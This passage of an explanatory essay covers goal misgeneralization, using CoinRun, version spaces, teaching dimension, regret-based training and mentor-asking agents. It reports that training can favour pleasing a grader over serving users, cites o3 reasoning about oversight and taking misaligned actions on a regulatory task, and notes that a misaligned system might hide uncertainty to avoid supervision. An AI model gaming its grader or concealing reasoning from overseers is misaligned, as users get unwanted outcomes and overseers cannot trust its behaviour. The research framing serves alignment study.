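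The equations don't mention a grader, either. The term p could also stand for answers in which the system thinks about what the user wants. If that helped as much as thinking about the grader and transferred as well, variety would favour it equally. The essay's argument supports broad strategies over narrow ones. It supports pleasing the grader over serving the user only where the grader rewards something users don't want, or where thinking about the grader is a quicker way to find out what succeeds.

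Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including some at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops this line of work into a general framework called trait selection decomposition. The framework lets researchers measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common, a question they have mostly argued about in words. The team argues that developers need to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common before they can address the root cause. They have tested the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines, so it is better supported than the essay's toy model.

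### Narrow proxies and the broad one

More varied training tasks can rule out narrow proxies. When a few CoinRun levels had the coin in a different place, agents that had run past it began to collect it. Essay tasks similarly rule out "pass the tests", because essays have no tests to pass. Variety can't rule out "please the grader" in this way, because a grader's approval determines the reward in every new environment. "Serve the user" also still fits if every new grader is accurate. But each new type of task may have a grader that rewards something users don't want, and such mistakes are evidence only against the intended goal. Adding tasks that are hard to grade could therefore leave "please the grader" as the only simple goal that still fits the training data.

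The o3 results do not test this prediction, because all four checkpoints came from one run, and Højmark and colleagues did not compare varied training with uniform training. The gap grew as training continued, but this could reflect the amount of reinforcement learning. Varied training also does not always have this effect. OpenAI trained a model on conversations about 15 beneficial traits, covering many subjects, and the model behaved better on most evaluations, including tests of cheating.

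The alignment training that followed o3's capabilities run shows how hard it is to separate the two goals by further training. On a task that could not be completed honestly, it barely changed how often the model reasoned about rewards or oversight (62.1 per cent before, 58.3 per cent after). On the task with regulatory reports, such reasoning fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, and misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI could not determine whether the model had started to act well for better reasons or had only stopped writing about its grader.

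## Adding data to narrow the set, or acting only where the goals agree

Further training did not clearly separate the goal of serving the user from the goal of pleasing the grader in o3. In a version space, one example is enough to separate any two hypotheses if someone can find a case where they disagree and label it correctly. Moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels added such examples, and so did training Claude on answers that gave ethical reasons. Researchers have also developed ways to search for such examples systematically. Another option is to leave the choice of goal open and act only where the remaining goals agree.

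### The most useful question

A version space learner can choose which instances to ask about. *Concept Learning*, a set of course notes, recommends picking an instance that half of the surviving hypotheses accept and the other half reject, because either answer then eliminates half of them. If such an instance is available at every step, ten questions reduce 1,024 hypotheses to one.

When the coin game allows all 16 labellings, four hypotheses fit the training data, and the coin-only state splits them evenly. If that state earns a reward, "C" and "C or R" remain. The end-only state separates those two, so two more labels are enough to identify "C".

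When only conjunctions are allowed, the three remaining hypotheses are "C and R", "C" and "R", so no state splits them evenly. A reward in the coin-only state rules out "R" and "C and R", so one label is enough to identify "C". If that state gives no reward, "R" and "C and R" remain, and the learner needs a second label.

Restricting the goals to conjunctions replaces one label. If the coin-only state is labeled as earning a reward, it follows that the end-only state does not earn one, because the only goal that fits the training data and rewards both states is "C or R", which is not a conjunction. A stronger bias reduces the data needed by fixing some labels in advance, but the learner then relies on those labels being right.

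### How many examples a teacher needs

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, consider a helpful teacher who knows the target concept and chooses the examples. A teaching sequence for a concept is a list of labelled examples that fits only that concept in the hypothesis space. The teaching dimension is the smallest number of examples that is enough to teach any concept in the space. A teaching sequence has to work for every learner that fits the data, whatever its preferences. That suits neural networks, whose preferences developers don't fully know.

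If every labelling is allowed, the teacher has to label every instance, since labels for the others never settle an omitted one. That means four examples in the coin game and more than a million with 20 features. For conjunctions, Goldman and Kearns prove that a target that depends on r of n features needs

min(r + 2, n + 1)

examples. "C" depends on one feature, so it needs three examples whether there are two features or 20. The teacher shows two accepted cases that both include the coin but differ in every other feature, and a rejected case that matches one of them except that the coin is missing. In the coin game, these can be "both", "coin only" and "neither". Training had already supplied the first and last.

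With 20 features, the basic PAC guarantee required 532 random examples for conjunctions, and even those might never show the coin apart from the right-hand end. A learner that chooses its own questions can need more examples than a teacher would give, because it doesn't know the target. If it first asks about the end-only state and the answer is "no reward", both "C" and "C and R" still fit.

Some simple-looking concepts are very hard to teach. Goldman and Kearns describe a hypothesis space in which one concept accepts every instance and each of the others accepts all but one. The space has VC dimension one, but teaching the concept that accepts everything requires showing every instance, since each example rules out just one possible exception. The same difficulty arises in teaching "be honest in every situation" when the alternatives are all the goals of the form "be honest except in situation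 x". A learner that expected a helpful teacher to point out any exception could infer from a single ordinary example that there was none.

Computer scientists are still developing measures for cooperative pairs of teachers and learners. Simon and Telle (2026), in *Matching-based Parameters in Machine Teaching*, compare several based on matching each concept with its own small set of labelled examples. A learner can use such a match only if it knows how the teacher chooses examples, and developers have no reason to expect a network in training to know this.

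### Searching for levels where the agent fails

Developers seldom have a list of the surviving goals, so they can't work out which level would distinguish them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead look for levels in which the agent does badly. The agent's regret in a level is the best possible return minus the return it gets. Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training adds an adversary that keeps selecting levels with high regret, and the agent learns to minimize its worst regret. If a CoinRun character always runs to the right, the adversary will favour levels where that misses the coin, even without any information about the rival goal.

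They prove that this removes the problem when training is close to ideal. An agent that can see which level it is in could in principle have no regret in any level. If training comes within ε of that result, the agent's regret is at most ε in every level, so its average regret is also at most ε, however often each level occurs later. Their other theorem shows that ordinary training has no such guarantee.

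The experiments used three grid worlds in which a mouse looked for cheese in a corner, looked for cheese on a dish, or collected keys to open chests. The team varied the share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from the unintended one, from 0.001 per cent to 10 per cent. With ordinary training, agents pursued the unintended goal until that share reached about 10 per cent in the corner and key environments, and about 1 per cent in the dish environment. In CoinRun, moving the coin in only 2 per cent of levels made agents run past it far less often.

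All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner environment when 1 per cent of training levels distinguished the goals. The strongest method, whose adversary could edit levels and knew the best possible score in each, succeeded in all three environments at every nonzero share tested. When no training level distinguished the goals, editing helped only if it could create one that did.

Knowing the best possible score matters a great deal. Without it, the adversary used the highest score the agent had achieved in a level. In the distinguishing key levels, where chests were scarce, agents rarely scored high by chance, so the adversary underestimated the regret there. The level-editing method did worse than ordinary training in that case.

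Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can train on levels that distinguish the goals once they find them, and that the reward in those levels is correct. The second assumption is hard to meet for language models. If the reward comes from a fallible grader, a model that always gets the grader's highest score has zero regret on every task, so the adversary will never find one where the model is penalized.

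### Predictors that fit the data but disagree elsewhere

Another approach is to train several members of the version space and compare them. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) did this for classifiers in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. In their example, all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass and all the camels on sand, so a network could sort the images by animal or by background. They gave one network several output heads. Each head had to label the training images correctly, and its predictions on new, unlabelled images had to be as independent as possible of the other heads' predictions.

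They measured dependence by mutual information, which is how much one head's predictions reveal about another's. Suppose the new data for the coin game contain all four types of end state equally often. Two heads that both learned "C" would share one bit of information. A head that learned "C" would share 0.31 bits with one that learned "C or R", and none with one that learned "R". Heads that learned "C and R" and "C or R" would share 0.12 bits. So the method would favour "C" and "R", the pair that the general-to-specific order could not rank. But the result depends on the new data. If the data contained only coin-only and end-only states, "C" and "R" would always give opposite answers and share a full bit.

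A person then labels the new images the heads disagree on most, and the system keeps the most accurate head. One picture of a cow in a desert can be enough to choose between them. In experiments where the misleading feature matched the label perfectly in training, the method did better with four labels from the new data than two fine-tuning methods did with 128.

Armstrong and colleagues applied a similar idea to CoinRun, using their company's proprietary algorithm. They let an agent explore 50 levels with moved coins but gave it no rewards. The algorithm used these levels and the original training data to produce two candidate reward functions, which corresponded to "C" and "R". A person could choose between them by looking at one image for each. After further training on the chosen candidate, the agent got the coin in 71.7 per cent of test levels, compared with 59.1 per cent for the ordinary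 agent.

A label helps so much in both cases because the right hypothesis is already among the system's candidates. If every head relied on some aspect of the background, even the most accurate head would misclassify cows in other places.

### Treating requirements as examples

Designers often want several things from a system, and no single reward captures them all. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose Aligned-PAC learning, a framework for training a system on many separate requirements and testing it on others that the developers have held back.

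A requirement consists of a loss function that scores the system's behaviour, a distribution of situations, and a maximum acceptable average loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might measure how closely it imitates human drivers on ordinary roads, and another how often it crashes in hazardous situations. Once the car meets the imitation requirement, imitating people more closely brings no further benefit, so it can't make up for crashes.

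Let r_t(h) be the average loss of a system h on requirement t, and τ_t the threshold, with all losses and thresholds between 0 and 1. The violation is r_t(h) − τ_t if that is positive and zero otherwise. R(h; T) is the average squared violation over the whole family of requirements, T, and R(h; T_train) is the average over those used in training. The misalignment gap is

G(h) = R(h; T) − R(h; T_train).

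If the gap is large and positive, success on the training requirements overstates how well the system meets new ones. A small gap is not enough on its own to show that the system meets the requirements, because a system that violates old and new requirements equally has no gap.

Their first theorem gives a number of tests that is sufficient to estimate the gap to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The evaluators draw N new requirements from the family and make N draws from the training requirements, with repeats allowed. They then test the system on k fresh examples for each draw, where

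N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up.

For an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, ln(4/δ) is ln 80, or about 4.382. That gives N = 3,506 and k = 10, so the evaluators need 3,506 fresh requirements and 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples. Each of the two averages can be off by ε/4 because the evaluators sample only some requirements, and by another ε/4 because random variation in a small number of examples inflates the squared violations. The gap can therefore be off by at most ε.

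The result applies to a system of any size because it doesn't depend on how training selected the system. But the developers must finalize the system before the test, and a revised version needs fresh requirements.

With an error of 0.1, this test also might not distinguish a system that exceeds every threshold by 0.3 from one that meets them all, because the first system's average squared violation is only 0.09. Another of their tests needs far fewer examples. The evaluators draw 60 requirements from the family, test the system on 35 examples of each, and accept it only if it meets every threshold. A system that violates more than 10 per cent of the family's requirements by more than 0.1 has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. However, a system that only just meets the thresholds may fail by chance.

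Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also propose a training method that, like the minimax-regret adversary, gives more weight to whatever the system currently gets wrong. It trains a new model in each round, then chooses among all of them at random. The guarantee assumes that a single model could meet almost every requirement with room to spare. For 100 requirements, a margin of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, about 24,000 rounds are enough by their theorem. The guarantee covers only the training requirements, and they leave open how many a system must train on to meet new ones.

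The most important assumption is that the requirements come from a family that represents the designers' intention. If every requirement in the coin game placed the coin at the right-hand end, an agent with the goal "R" would meet the held-out requirements too, and its gap would be zero. If one requirement in a hundred moved the coin, a random set of 60 would have a 55 per cent chance of including none that did. The basic PAC guarantee has the same limitation for individual examples.

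Working with requirements may still help, because people can often describe a situation that matters even if it rarely occurs in ordinary data. For example, "Fetch the coin wherever it is" is easy to write down. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua warn that a long list of near-duplicate requirements could leave out important parts of the task. They suggest that an AI system could generate requirements, but note that it might miss the same things as the system under test.

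### Asking for help where the goals disagree

No set of training examples or requirements covers every situation. The AI safety researcher Benjamin Plaut argues that systems in the real world will inevitably meet unfamiliar cases and should learn to recognize them and act cautiously. He imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and later finds a vase there. Its training doesn't determine whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral, so the robot should ask or wait.

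Candidate elimination can decline to classify a case unless all the surviving hypotheses agree. An agent can sometimes satisfy several goals without asking which one is intended. In CoinRun, taking the coin ends the level but reaching the right-hand wall does not. If the way back is passable, the character can run to the wall first and then return for the coin, achieving both "reach the end" and "touch the coin".

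Armstrong and colleagues tested a related compromise, a "prudent" agent that maximized the average of the two candidate rewards. It got the coin in 65.4 per cent of levels, about halfway between the ordinary agent and the one that had a person's answer. But averaging is less cautious than requiring agreement, because a large gain under one goal can outweigh a serious loss under another.

Asking works only if the agent notices there is something to ask about. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a CoinRun agent on levels with the coin at the end. They then tested it on 1,000 levels where the coin had been moved, and let it ask for its next move from an expert, a second agent that had trained on such levels. In one set of tests, the first agent asked whenever it was unsure which action to take. This improved its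 results, but it usually asked only after reaching the right-hand wall and rarely when it met the coin.

The team also tried having the agent ask for help when an anomaly detector found unusual features, either in the game's images or in the agent's internal activity. Both versions did better than relying on the agent's uncertainty, but neither clearly beat asking at random moments, probably because random requests often brought help early in the level.

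Trinh and colleagues trained two more systems to decide when to ask, using the moved-coin levels themselves, to find out how much better the timing could be. The system given the game's images asked 11.4 per cent of the time when a coin was present and never when there was no coin. The system given only the first agent's internal activity asked 6.1 per cent of the time when a coin was present and 13.4 per cent when there was no coin. It seems to have learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the first agent did not represent the coin at all.

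If they are right, this agent had no disagreement to detect, because training had left it with something like "R" and nothing corresponding to "C". A system that asks for help when goals conflict must keep the alternatives available, as Lee and colleagues' separate heads do. Plaut reports that in later work a simple rule, asking after spending a long time on a level, did better than sophisticated detectors. That rule helps in CoinRun because an agent can recover from running past a coin, but in the vase example the help would come too late.

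Language models can act cautiously without an expert to consult. Plaut and collaborators told language-model agents in their prompts that they could quit, and should do so if they couldn't rule out negative consequences. On scales from 0 to 3, safety rose by 0.4 and helpfulness fell by 0.03. But the instruction specified which consequences to worry about, so the result doesn't show that the models could recognize a conflict between goals that fit their training.

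### The cost of requiring agreement

The more hypotheses survive, the less often they all agree. A learner that keeps every labelling has to ask about every case it has not seen, as Mitchell's argument showed. Even a modest number of goals can rule out most actions. If each goal independently ruled out 5 per cent of possible actions, 20 goals would leave 36 per cent permitted, and 100 would leave 0.6 per cent. People can answer only so many questions, and a car on a motorway can't always wait for an answer. Doing nothing is also an action that some goals may rule out.

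Plaut and collaborators have proved that, in some settings where mistakes can be irreversible, one of their algorithms eventually performs about as well as the mentor it consults, while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero. Plaut acknowledges that a misaligned system might hide its uncertainty to avoid supervision, and intends the approach as part of training, not as a way to catch such systems.

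Narrowing the hypothesis space reduces the number of labels the learner requests, but the narrower space may exclude the intended goal. Suppose the designers want "C or R" and the learner considers only conjunctions. After a reward for the coin-only state, "C" is its only surviving hypothesis, so it rejects the end-only state without requesting a label. The correct label for that state would empty the version space, but the learner never requests it, because it requests labels only when its hypotheses disagree. To catch the error, designers would have to check some of the cases on which all the hypotheses agree, which would take some of the labelling that the narrower space had saved.
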